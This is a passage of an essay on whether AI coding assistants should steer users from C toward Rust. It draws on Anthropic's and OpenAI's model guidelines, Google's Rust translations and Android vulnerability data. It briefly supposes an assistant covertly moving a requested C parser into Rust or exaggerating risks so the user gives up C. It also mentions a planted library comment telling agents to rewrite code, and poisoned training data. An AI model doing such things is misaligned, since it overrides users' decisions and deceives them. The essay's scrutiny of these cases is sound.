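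1. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave the library's roughly 3,000 lines of C to Google's Gemini model and asked for Rust. They kept the names of the original functions so that existing programs could call the new version in the same way.
2. The engineers corrected the first translation by hand. Gemini had trouble with which part of the program owned each piece of memory and for how long, especially where Rust met C.
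3. They ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and compared the resulting images bit by bit. Gemini helped to repair the Rust code over several rounds.
4. For six days, an automated system also fed generated files to the library, 200 million runs in all.

Checking the new program against the old one catches mistakes that the Rust compiler can't, such as a memory-safe translation that draws the wrong picture. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, calls a rewrite that is "safe but wrong" "useless" in its description of a similar project.

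The comparison also revealed two faults in the original C. The decompression code mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier fix had introduced an out-of-bounds write. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write as a vulnerability, but Google was already running the Rust version and wasn't affected. Because Google now trusted the library to handle memory safely, it could also stop decoding images in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit the damage from a break-in), which shortened the slowest response times.

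However, giflib was a nearly ideal candidate. Its maintainers describe it as mature code that needs "only occasional very minor bugfixes", so the original hardly changed during the translation. GIF files to test it on are also plentiful. Programs with less predictable behaviour are harder to compare. *RustAssure* (2025) points out that C and Rust versions can legitimately return different values, such as memory addresses, so a mismatch doesn't always indicate an error. Ordinary tests can also miss large parts of a complex program.

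Curl is a harder case because it changes every day. In autumn 2026, Stenberg learned of two outside projects that had recreated it in Rust. In one, agents converted 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, reportedly for $8,600. In the same period, curl's developers fixed a little over 200 bugs and a few vulnerabilities, and the Rust version had none of these fixes. Stenberg doesn't find the conversion very surprising, since curl has thorough documentation and thousands of tests, and AI models have trained on its code for years. "Writing code *once* was never the big deal," Stenberg writes. The hard part is maintaining the program for decades without breaking the software that depends on it.

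Stenberg acknowledges that the people behind the Rust version could convert curl's new changes as they arrive. AI would make this easier, but somebody still has to run the project, answer users and decide what to do when the two versions differ. This is less of a problem for Bun, because its own developers chose to switch. Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite widely used open-source libraries in Rust, especially those that lack resources. These libraries would gain a lot from safer code, but they also have the fewest people available to learn Rust and maintain the result.

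Other translations have also needed close supervision. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* describes how developers of the Ladybird browser moved one component to Rust using hundreds of small prompts, stopping often to clean up. But the remaining human effort can be modest. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports that in tests of a translation system called Rustine, developers needed about 4.5 hours on average to finish translations that hadn't passed every test.

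AI has therefore greatly weakened the cost argument against translating self-contained libraries with good tests. The argument is still strong for large systems that many people change at once. It hardly applies to a new program, which has no code to translate, but the surrounding libraries and staff can still make C the cheaper choice.

### One adviser for millions of programmers

When teams choose their programming languages independently, they make different mistakes, and each can learn from how the others' choices turn out. If they all follow the same assistant, they can all make the same mistake, even if its advice is usually right. Most new GitHub projects already show traces of coding agents, and a handful of companies supply the leading models.

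An assistant might recommend Rust for drivers, where it makes sense, and gradually start recommending it for programs better suited to Go or Python. It might favour a Rust library that its maintainers later abandon. A model can also pick up a passing fashion in programming from what people write online. If its users then publish more code in the fashionable language, the next model has more of it to learn from. By the time anyone notices a problem, thousands of companies may depend on code that none of their staff would have chosen to write.

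Programs that share tools also share the flaws in those tools. The memory-safety bugs that Bae described in Rust's own core and standard libraries could affect many Rust programs at once. Sutter cites a related warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that one maliciously altered piece of training data can affect millions of applications. Schneier was writing about attacks on AI models, but an honest mistake in how a company trains its assistant would spread just as widely.

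An assistant also influences the industry when it stays silent, which is a difficulty for this argument. If the user hasn't named a language, the assistant will follow whatever preferences it acquired in training. If the user has named C, its silence helps preserve C's popularity, which owes a lot to history and habit. Many programs also depend on the same C libraries, so a single error in a popular one already exposes a huge number of programs.

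An assistant that chose among Rust, Go, Java and Swift to suit each project wouldn't push everyone in the same direction. If its developer discovers a mistake, it can correct the advice for all users in the next version. Programs already written would stay as they were, however, so a shared error is most dangerous for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the choice of language for a large system. The concern about concentration is therefore a good reason to avoid a uniform push toward Rust, but it hardly justifies giving no advice.

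### Why C++'s leading figures want to improve it

The pump engineer chose C because of constraints. Other users choose C++ because they think it has a good future, and some of the language's leading figures have argued that it does. Sutter wrote *C++ safety, in context* while chairing the international committee that maintains the C++ standard. Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, has proposed many of the safety measures the committee is now considering.

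Sutter concedes much of the security agencies' criticism. He says it is "Too Easy By Default" to write vulnerabilities in C++, even for experienced developers, and that C++ silently accepts code other languages would reject. He also calls memory-safe languages "wonderful" but says they aren't a "silver bullet", because many serious attacks exploit something other than memory errors.

Sutter's plan concentrates on four kinds of error: treating data as the wrong type, going outside a buffer's bounds, reading a variable before it has a value, and using an object after its lifetime has ended. Sutter argues that cutting these vulnerabilities by 98% would put C++ on a par with memory-safe languages, and estimates that new and updated code could achieve this. Sutter thinks removing the last 2% isn't worthwhile because new C++ code would no longer work smoothly with existing C++. The 98% estimate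 assumes stricter rules, and it doesn't cover the many existing programs that haven't been updated.

The preference for improving C++ comes largely from the amount of C++ already in use. Some of it is so old that nobody understands it, and some belongs to outside companies that won't allow changes. Sutter argued in January 2025 that programmers can write or rewrite only a limited amount of code each year, so the committee can do the most good by making existing code safer without anyone editing it. AI translation has since raised that limit but not removed it.

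Efficiency is another reason to defer to the user's choice. In the December 2025 essay, Sutter argued that electricity and chips were the main limits on the growth of computing, which favours languages that get the most work out of both. Sutter named only three such general-purpose languages: C, C++ and Rust. This is a good argument against replacing C++ with Python in a data centre, but it doesn't favour C++ over Rust.

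Sutter reports that Stroustrup's approach has been to build "a subset of a superset". The committee first adds safe replacements for dangerous features, making a larger language. Programmers can then have the compiler forbid the dangerous features, which leaves a smaller and safer one. Stroustrup has advocated this since at least 2014. The rules for the smaller language are called profiles, and Stroustrup has drafted one for type safety and another for initialization.

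The committee also had a proposal from Sean Baxter, Safe C++, that would have added Rust-style checks on borrowed references. Baxter had built a working version, but the proposal lost out to profiles because it didn't fit as well with existing C++ code, according to wro.cpp (2026), a C++ community in Wrocław.

C++26, the newest version of the standard, delivers part of the plan. Reading an uninitialized local variable is no longer undefined behaviour, and a hardened standard library checks the bounds of many common operations. Teams can get both improvements in existing code by recompiling it. C++26 also introduces contracts, which let programmers state conditions that should hold when a function runs. But the committee put off enforceable profiles until C++29, as wro.cpp's *Memory safety in C++26 and beyond* explains.

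Even C++26 isn't official yet. The committee finished the technical work in March 2026, but the standard failed its first international approval ballot, mainly over objections to contracts. In November, the committee kept contracts, added a way to write checks that can't be switched off, and voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send the standard out for another ballot (Sutter, 2026, *C++26 is done (again)!*). Compilers already support much of C++26. For C++29, the committee plans to go through the language's cases of undefined behaviour one by one and write a specification for profiles. In June, Sutter said that guaranteeing a C++ program has no memory-safety bugs was a serious goal, but that "we're not there yet."

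An assistant can use some of these improvements without questioning the user's choice of C++. The parser's original three lines would still overflow in C++26, because the hardened library checks only its own operations and `memcpy` isn't one of them. If the assistant uses the library's `span` type for the buffer and the team compiles with hardening on, the program can stop when a message would overflow the buffer, much as the Rust version does. The code remains C++, and the team's reviewers can still read it.

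A user who asks for plain C benefits far less from this work. In a December 2025 essay, Sutter blames C for most of the language-related problem: "the problem child is C, not C++". His evidence was a 2019 comparison by the security company Mend.io, the only reputable public study he knew of that counted the two languages separately. If he is right, an assistant has better grounds for deferring to a user who asks for modern C++ than to one who asks for C. A C programmer who can't adopt Rust might be able to adopt C++, but an assistant that never mentions other languages won't suggest it.

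## The case for advising once and then complying

An assistant can also mention the safer language once and then write exactly what the user asked for. The pump's engineer loses a few seconds reading a sentence about Rust. A user who typed "in C" because an old tutorial used it may change their mind before the assistant has written much code. Supporters think this keeps much of the benefit of steering and leaves the decision with the person who knows the project. Of the three positions, it is the closest to the guidelines Anthropic and OpenAI have published for how their models should behave.

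Complying means writing the C as well as the assistant can, including both length checks in the parser. An assistant that recommended Rust and then wrote careless C would leave the user worse off than one that said nothing and wrote good C. The position also rules out recommending Rust again at the next request, unless something important about the project has changed.

### Anthropic's coding examples

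Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document, which it calls a constitution, about the values and conduct it wants from the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. Several of its examples come from programming, and three bear on the choice of language.

The most direct argument concerns expectations that users hold but might never think to mention. Claude should normally stay with the language the user is already working in and avoid "switching to a different coding language". Someone who asks for a new parser in a C project of 300,000 lines is unlikely to add that it should be in C. If Claude delivered Rust, they would have to discard it or take on a second compiler. Askell and colleagues write only that the user "probably" wants to keep the same language, so this presumption no longer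 holds if the user says "pick whatever language suits". Claude can still mention Rust. Askell and colleagues' example doesn't cover a new project that has no language yet.

In another example, Claude notices other bugs while fixing one. It should point them out, because the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them. This applies directly if Claude is editing one function and sees that another copies `length` bytes without a check. It applies less clearly to the use of C, which makes some bugs more likely and more dangerous but isn't itself a bug. Supporters of advising once have to argue that a user who would want to hear about a missing check would also want to hear about a language that adds the check automatically. That is plausible for a beginner but much less so for someone who has written C for twenty years.

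In the last example, the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude "can voice its concerns" but should still try to fix it the user's way. Across the examples, Claude *should* report bugs and respect the user's chosen method, but it *can* choose whether to object to that method. On that reading, Claude has to mention a missing length check but doesn't have to mention Rust.

Askell and colleagues give users authority over decisions "within their own life and purview", which may not cover software that strangers will run. They also distinguish the people whose instructions Claude follows from others whose interests it should weigh. Refusing to write C would still be hard to reconcile with their document, since they insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

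Anthropic is generally wary of rigid rules. It gives the example of training Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to mention Rust in every reply containing C could go wrong in the same way, because the remark would become a disclaimer, attached equally to a student's sorting exercise and a parser exposed to the internet.

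Anthropic calls the constitution a living document, so its examples could change, and has promised to keep the current version on its website. It also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the examples describe.

### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides any conflicting one below it:

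1. **Root.** Fixed rules in the Spec itself, mostly prohibitions, that no one can override in a conversation. They cover dangers such as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm.
2. **System.** Rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for example between products or for younger users.
3. **Developer.** Instructions from the company that builds a product on OpenAI's models, which is the operator in most coding tools.
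4. **User.** Requests from the person using the product.
5. **Guideline.** Defaults that the context alone can override, without anyone saying so.

A request for a parser in C is a user instruction that would not normally trigger a root rule, so the model should write C. If the operator has required C and the user asks for Rust, the model should follow the operator's rule. A preference for memory-safe languages would rank lowest, as a guideline. It would determine the language when a request gave no hint of one, and a folder full of C files would be enough to override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults similarly, as the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference.

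Instruction files that agents find in a project are a harder case. Under the Spec, text that a model reads through its tools has no authority of its own, because an attacker may have planted it. OpenAI clarified in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A team's own rule that all code must be in C would ordinarily qualify, but a comment in a downloaded library telling agents to rewrite everything in another language would not.

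OpenAI tells its models to answer unclear requests with a robust answer or a safe guess if they can, stating assumptions and asking questions where appropriate, but avoiding trivial ones. When a model is acting as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should lean towards caution and try to limit irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. For a fifty-line parser, this guidance favours writing the code and stating the assumption, since the user can have it redone in a minute, but for a new system that a team will build on for ten years, it favours asking first.

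The same edition addresses unrequested switching with the scope of autonomy, its term for the actions that the user and the model both understand the model may take. The model must stay within that scope even when going further looks better for the user. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the model should tell the user and seek approval. So an agent can propose writing the parser in Rust, but it can't switch to Rust first and explain afterwards.

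In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a fix to a memory leak in an image-processing function. The model answer adds a call to `free`, the C function that releases a block of memory, and reports the change without mentioning other languages. The example illustrates plain, competent compliance, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would disapprove of mentioning other languages, because OpenAI wrote it to explain scope.

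### What became of "Highlight possible misalignments"

In February 2025, OpenAI added a guideline called "Highlight possible misalignments" to its Model Spec. If a conversation seemed to be working against the user's long-term goals, the model should briefly say so and, once the user understood, respect their decision. The guideline built on a comparison of the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but accepts the final decision. The October 2025 edition kept the comparison and still referred to the guideline by name.

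On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that models increasingly have to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The new text also keeps the idea behind the February 2025 guideline. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and it can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

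The new wording suits the parser case better. The old guideline required the model to form a view of the user's long-term goals, and two source files reveal very little about those. The new one lets it consider only whether the user may be missing a fact that would matter to them. That is true of someone who doesn't know that Rust would stop the 5,000-byte message, but not of the pump's engineer. As in Anthropic's example, the model *can* raise the matter when appropriate, but the passage doesn't require it to.

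Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. For language choice, this would matter mainly to someone who lets an agent freely restructure a whole project.

OpenAI's Spec also limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions and bars it from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions very broadly. Reducing memory errors is a good cause, but an assistant that took it up unasked would have a goal of its own. A single remark is easier to defend as something the user would want to know. OpenAI could also write a preference for memory-safe languages into the Spec, where everyone could see and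 dispute it.

The tone of the remark also matters. When a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and mention the industry's heavy regulation. OpenAI considers it a violation to start by asking the user to justify the business ethically. Similarly, an assistant could tell the user that a C parser needs a check on every length field, but it shouldn't open with a lecture on C's security record.

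### Engineers, programmers and doctors

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five values is care, which includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. Professionals have long had clients who ignore their advice, although the rules of their professions only partly fit an assistant.

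Engineers have the most explicit rule. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to tell their client or employer when they believe a project won't succeed. If someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. In an ordinary disagreement, then, an engineer can give advice and carry on with the work.

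Choosing C for the pump wouldn't usually reach that threshold, because assessors regularly approve safety equipment that runs on C. Shipping the pump's parser without the length check might. The comparison is weaker here because an engineer who has spent months on the pump knows which other safeguards exist, whereas the assistant may have seen two files and misread both. OpenAI also rules out whistleblowing on the model's own initiative. The duty to tell the people in charge still applies. An agent that has left a known risk in place can record it in the description of its change, where a reviewer will see it, which informs the client without going around them.

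The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, is closer in subject. It requires members to avoid harm, evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, and report signs of danger. They may have to go outside their organization if its leaders do nothing. The code adds that capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm, and this matters more for an assistant. A programmer with a mistaken worry about C bothers one employer, but an assistant trained to have the same worry would repeat it to everyone who asks for C. Unlike an assistant, ACM members also have a personal stake in their work, since they can decline a job and colleagues can later ask them why they accepted it.

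The single remark most closely resembles informed consent in medicine, where a doctor explains the significant risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives, and the patient decides. Under the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a risk is significant if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think so, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. The test adapts well to the parser, because a reasonable beginner writing code for the open internet would want to know that some languages stop an overrun automatically. For an exercise in a C course, the risk is trivial and the student can't choose another language anyway.

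Medicine also shows why an assistant shouldn't bury its warning at the end of a long reply, since a patient who hasn't understood the risk hasn't given informed consent. But patients mostly risk their own bodies, while a programmer who writes a router's parser in C may be accepting the risk for everyone who buys the router, none of whom took part in the conversation. Informed consent can't settle how much that should count, because the dispute is about who is entitled to decide.

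### Settling the matter in advance

A team can make the remark unnecessary by writing down its decision where agents will read it. The pump's developers might put this in their project file:

```text
Language: C. Our assessor has approved this compiler for C only.
Do not propose other languages for firmware.
Check every length field against the buffer AND the bytes received.
Review this rule when we change the chip.
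```

The first line includes a reason, which few such files do. The reason takes only nine words and lets the agent judge when the rule no longer applies. If someone later uses the same repository for a desktop program that reads the pump's logs, the agent can see that the reason doesn't cover it. If the line said only "all code in C", the agent would probably write the desktop program in C too. The last line guards against the rule staying in force after the people who wrote it are gone.

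Standing instructions can also favor memory-safe languages. A company could require Rust or Go for all new network-facing code and allow C only with a manager's approval. An assistant that questions a request for C is then following its operator's policy, and the programmer knows whom to ask for an exception.

Ready-made security instructions for coding assistants don't address the choice of language. OpenSSF's sample file, described earlier, has the assistant write C more carefully without recommending another language. Project CodeGuard, an open collection of security rules that Cisco released in 2025, has a rule for C and C++ that requires the assistant to flag dangerous functions and use safer ones in new code. A team that installs either gets safer code in the same language, which is the second row of the earlier scale.

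Rules that swap one function for another wouldn't be enough for the parser. The classic dangerous function, `strcpy`, copies text until it meets an end marker and takes no limit. The parser uses `memcpy`, which does take a limit, but the sender supplies it. Some compilers offer a stricter version, `memcpy_s`, which also takes the size of the destination and would reject the 5,000 bytes. But it can't check how many bytes arrived, so the message that gives its length as 200 bytes and carries 10 would still leak memory. The third line of the pump team's file covers both cases because it describes the check rather than a particular function.

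If a team has no project file, an assistant with a memory can partly replace it. Newsroom America reported that the revised Spec has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. An assistant that remembers the engineer's answer about the certified compiler needn't suggest Rust again the following week. Mowshowitz notes that the model should also avoid overgeneralizing from such history, since an engineer who needs C for a pump may be happy to use TypeScript for a website. The engineer's colleagues would still each hear the suggestion once, which is a reason to write a project file.

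### The parser in four situations

If the user hasn't named a language, the assistant has no instruction to comply with, so this position's default has to come from the case for steering. The assistant should also be open about the choice. For an ordinary server, it might write the parser in Go and add: "You didn't name a language, so I used Go, which stops the program if a message overruns the buffer. If this has to run on a small device or link into C code, tell me and I'll redo it." The second sentence matters more than the first because the user can learn from it when Go would be the wrong choice.

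If the user is starting a new project and asks for C, the assistant writes the parser in C with both checks and adds a short note: "This checks the claimed length against the buffer and against the bytes received. Rust would make checks like these automatically, including in code you add later. If C isn't a requirement, I can write it in Rust instead." The note is specific to the task, doesn't guess why the user chose C, and doesn't need a reply. For a larger job, the assistant should raise the point in its plan, before it writes any code: "I'll build this in C as you asked. It will read data from the internet, so Rust is worth considering if nothing ties you to C. Shall I go ahead in C?"

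In the existing C codebase, the assistant should keep to C, and suggesting another language will usually be pointless. Reporting problems it finds nearby is more useful. For example, it could say, "The new parser has both length checks. The old one in `legacy.c` copies the body without checking its length, so a hostile message could overwrite memory. I haven't changed it. Do you want me to?" This closely follows Anthropic's example about other bugs. However, security agencies recommend memory-safe languages for new components in exposed areas, so if the parser will be a separate program with a narrow connection to the rest, the assistant has good reason to mention Rust once.

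When a team rule requires C, the assistant follows it and doesn't ask the programmer to defend a rule they may not have helped write. If the programmer asks for Rust anyway, the assistant can explain: "The project's instructions require C, so I've kept to C. Whoever maintains them could make an exception for this parser." If the assistant sees a serious reason to revisit the rule, it is better to give that reason in the description of the code change than in the conversation, because the people who can change the rule may read it there.

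New facts can justify raising the issue again. Suppose a user says that a C parser will run on a test bench, then a month later asks the assistant to connect it to the internet. C was a reasonable choice when only the user could send the parser messages. Telling the user that the risk has changed isn't nagging, even if the assistant has already mentioned Rust.

An assistant can appear to advise once and then comply while still overriding the user's choice. It might write the C parser but quietly put the risky part in a Rust library, so that the user learns of the need for a Rust compiler only when the build fails. Or it might exaggerate the danger until the user gives up on C, which leaves the user only formally in charge of a decision the assistant has already made. Disclosing a switch isn't enough to justify it, because a user who asks for C and receives Rust with a candid explanation still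 hasn't received a C parser.

### Where one remark falls short

Users may not read the advice, and whether unrequested warnings change what developers do is an empirical question. If they don't, advising once and then complying is no more effective than deferring. Ignored warnings can even do some harm by teaching people to skip what the assistant tells them. OpenAI similarly warns that frequent permission requests for trivial steps could get users into the habit of approving everything.

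Language is also just one of many things an assistant might reasonably mention. The parser may not check who is sending the messages, or may depend on a library that nobody maintains. Each remark can be sensible, but six in one reply will irritate the user. If the assistant mentions only the most important problem, it should choose the missing sender check over the use of C. An assistant following a general rule to mention memory safety would fairly often raise the wrong problem.

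Advising once is harder in long agent sessions. An agent working overnight may reach the parser when nobody is there to answer. If it stops to ask, the team loses hours, but if it continues in C, thousands of lines may depend on that choice by morning. When several agents share a large job, the one writing the parser may give its advice to another agent, which has no authority to change the language and may leave the advice out of its summary. The Spec requires delegated agents to work within the same scope as the agent that assigned the work, which prevents an unapproved switch but doesn't ensure that the advice reaches a person.

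The agent should ideally raise the choice of language in its plan, while somebody is still reading. If the need for a parser emerges only later, the agent can make the choice easy to undo. OpenAI tells models to prefer reversible approaches, which here means putting the parser in its own file and having the rest of the program call it through two or three functions. The agent's final report should begin with the choice and the reason for it. A developer who reads the report in the morning can then replace the parser's functions with Rust versions of the same name, much as Google did with giflib. This doesn't help if the developer merges the work without reading the report.

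The most serious objection is that complying can still hurt people who never saw the advice, such as a router's owner. Supporters can reply that the assistant also wrote both length checks, so the parser is safer than one the programmer might have written alone. But someone may later add a third buffer without a check, perhaps by hand or with a different assistant, and C won't prevent it.

The objection is stronger if the user also rejects the checks, for example by asking the assistant to remove the comparison with the buffer size because it slows the router down. The assistant would then be knowingly introducing a vulnerability. Anthropic's example of fixing a bug the user's way doesn't obviously cover this case, since in most disagreements about a fix the user suffers the consequences of being wrong. An assistant could write C for anyone who asks and still, without contradiction, decline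 to remove a check that protects other people's equipment. It could also measure the delay first, as two integer comparisons per message are very unlikely to be slowing the router.

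## How much security a change of language buys

Steering takes away some of users' freedom and often gives them extra work, so the case for it depends on how many serious flaws it prevents. If careful C with modern defences is nearly as secure as Rust, an assistant that defers does little harm. The most detailed evidence comes from Google's Android team, which has written millions of lines of Rust alongside its C++ and counted the memory errors in each.

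### Where the 70% figure comes from

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure comes from two old counts. In February 2019, Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that memory errors made up roughly 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed through security updates each year since 2006. *LLM Assistance for Memory Safety* (Mohammed, Lal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, still quotes this estimate. In 2020, the Chromium project, which develops the code underneath Google's Chrome browser, examined 912 security bugs that it had rated high or critical since 2015. About 70% were memory errors, and around half of those were uses after free.

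Both counts describe large, old products written mainly in C and C++. They don't show how many flaws a new program will contain, and the share of memory errors can be very different in other C programs. Stenberg estimates that it was only 17.3% in curl in 2026. A share can also fall because people get better at finding other kinds of flaw. The figure is also out of date at Google, where memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and first fell below 20% in 2025.

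### What Google measured on Android

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported the 2025 figure in November of that year. The figure covers C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust changes to the Android platform, made by Google and by outside open-source projects. The year had almost two months left, but Android's 90-day patch window made the result close to final.

Android achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so new code tends to have the most flaws per line. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Once a team writes its new code in a safer language, the total number of vulnerabilities falls even though the old C++ remains in use.

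Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is a density of 0.2 known vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical density of close to 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines for Android's C and C++. The C and C++ figure is about 5,000 times higher, though Vander Stoep claims only a reduction of more than 1,000-fold.

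Google also measured how smoothly the work went. It compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages:

- The team had to roll back (undo after accepting) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.
- Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review.
- They needed about 20% fewer revisions.

Rust needs slightly fewer lines than C++ on average to do the same work, so matching changes by size slightly favoured C++. Rust's review advantage grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team was becoming more expert in the language. A team new to Rust shouldn't expect the same result.

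These figures weaken the argument that safety must slow a team down. They don't prove that Rust caused the whole difference, because Google didn't assign languages at random. A Rust change may belong to a new, self-contained service, while a C++ change of the same length alters an old service with many interdependent parts. The change to the old service would be more likely to break something whatever language it was written in.

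### A component of 20,000 lines

Suppose the network parser grows into a component of 20,000 lines (0.02 million) that handles several kinds of message. At Android's C and C++ density of 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, it would have 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 on average. At Android's Rust density of 0.2 per million lines, it would have 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 on average, or one vulnerability in every 250 such components.

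The true advantage could be much smaller than Android's figures imply. The table shows the result for several possible ratios, keeping the C figure at 20. The third column assumes that vulnerabilities occur independently, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*), where *n* is the expected number.

| Rust's advantage over C and C++ | Expected memory vulnerabilities in Rust | Chance of at least one | Vulnerabilities prevented |
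|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 | 86% | 18 |
| 100-fold | 0.2 | 18% | 19.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.02 | 2% | 19.98 |
| 5,000-fold | 0.004 | 0.4% | 19.996 |

A 10-fold advantage prevents 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities, and raising it to 5,000-fold prevents only two more. The difference between 2 remaining vulnerabilities and 0.004 still matters, because an attacker may need just one. Attacks that combine several flaws to get past a program's defences also become much harder when flaws are rare.

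The number prevented depends far more on the C figure. If a careful team using current tools would write C with 50 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, the 20,000-line component would start with one on average, and no language could prevent more than that. As a rough check, people found 14 memory vulnerabilities in curl's roughly 185,000 lines of C in 2026, or 76 per million lines in less than a year. At that rate, they would find one or two a year in the component. The curl figure doesn't contradict Android's 1,000, because it counts only one year's discoveries in a program that experts have searched for decades. But the answer can change a lot with the program and the way people count.

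### Why the ratio may mislead

Android's Rust figure rests on a single vulnerability in 5 million lines of code, but chance alone can't explain Rust's lead. For a count of one, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 vulnerabilities. The upper end works out to 1.1 per million lines, which would still put Rust about 900 times ahead.

The more serious possibility is that most of the memory vulnerabilities in Android's Rust are still undiscovered. Google has found one in those 5 million lines. There would have to be about 50 for the true advantage to be only 100-fold, and about 500 for it to be only 10-fold. Fifty seems possible if nobody has searched very hard, but 500 is hard to believe in software that Google and outside researchers have strong reasons to examine.

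Search methods have also improved greatly since Google published. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Over six months, the company's models identified more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects, of which people had managed to review about 6,000. A count from before this improvement may depend as much on the search methods as on the code. The same tools will also find more errors in C, so the ratio could move in either direction.

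The comparison is uneven partly because people have had many years to find vulnerabilities in Android's C and C++ and much less time to find them in its Rust. The C and C++ figure also includes code from before some of today's checks existed, so new C++ written with those checks should do better than the historical average.

Google's engineers have training in Rust, thorough reviews and a large security team. An ordinary company may make more mistakes in Rust, but it would probably make more in C too, where more depends on the programmer's care. Google's results could therefore either overstate or understate the benefit elsewhere. The Android figures also mostly describe programs that people wrote, so assessing the errors that AI models make in each language requires separate evidence.

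Raw counts of CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, can make Rust libraries look worse than they are. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, objects to comparing the two languages by these counts. The Rust community treats a library as faulty if any program without unsafe code could use it to cause a memory error, even if no existing program does so. C has no equivalent rule. If a C programmer passes `memcpy` the wrong length, people blame the programmer, not the function. A function in Rust's standard library that behaved the same way and could be called without unsafe code would itself count as a serious bug.

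Together, these problems are a good reason not to quote 5,000-fold or even 1,000-fold as the benefit an average user will get, but they don't come close to removing the benefit. An advantage of between 10-fold and several hundred-fold for new code seems a sensible working assumption, and the table shows that even the low end of that range provides most of the practical gain.

### Memory errors in Rust

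About 4% of Android's 5 million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, are inside `unsafe` blocks, which allows a rough check on the estimate. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep offers several possible reasons: an `unsafe` block leaves most of Rust's checks on, programmers usually wrap it in a small function whose safety they can judge separately, and reviewers look at it more carefully.

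The same assumption gives a pessimistic estimate for the 20,000-line component. With 4% unsafe code, it would have 800 unsafe lines and, at C's density, 0.8 memory vulnerabilities, which is 25 times fewer than if it were written in C. A driver with 20% unsafe code would have only five times fewer. The improvement could be smaller than these estimates, because an unsafe block often relies on a value calculated by the safe code around it, and a mistake there can also cause a memory error.

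Google's one vulnerability, CVE-2025-48530, was such an error, a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images. The basic mistake was the same as in the C parser. It would not have been exploitable on most Android phones, because Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which are stretches of addresses that no program may touch. When the overflow ran into one, the program crashed and the corruption stopped. The crash also helped Google find the bug, although its crash reports didn't at first identify an overflow as the cause, which slowed the response. People often present this kind of hardening as an alternative to Rust, and in this case it caught an error that Rust had let through.

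Rust's standard library has had such errors as well. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, sorts the ones that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found there in November 2026 into three patterns. In each, the library's unsafe code relied on something it should have checked:

1. **That other code won't panic.** A panic is Rust's way of stopping after an error. Suppose a function is rearranging a list and, for a moment, two entries refer to the same item. If it then calls the user's code and that code panics, the cleanup may free the item twice.
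2. **That the user's code is correct.** For example, unsafe code might ask a data type how many bytes it will supply, reserve that much memory, and then copy whatever arrives.
3. **That the underlying system behaves as expected.** The operating system might return a length that the library uses without checking it.

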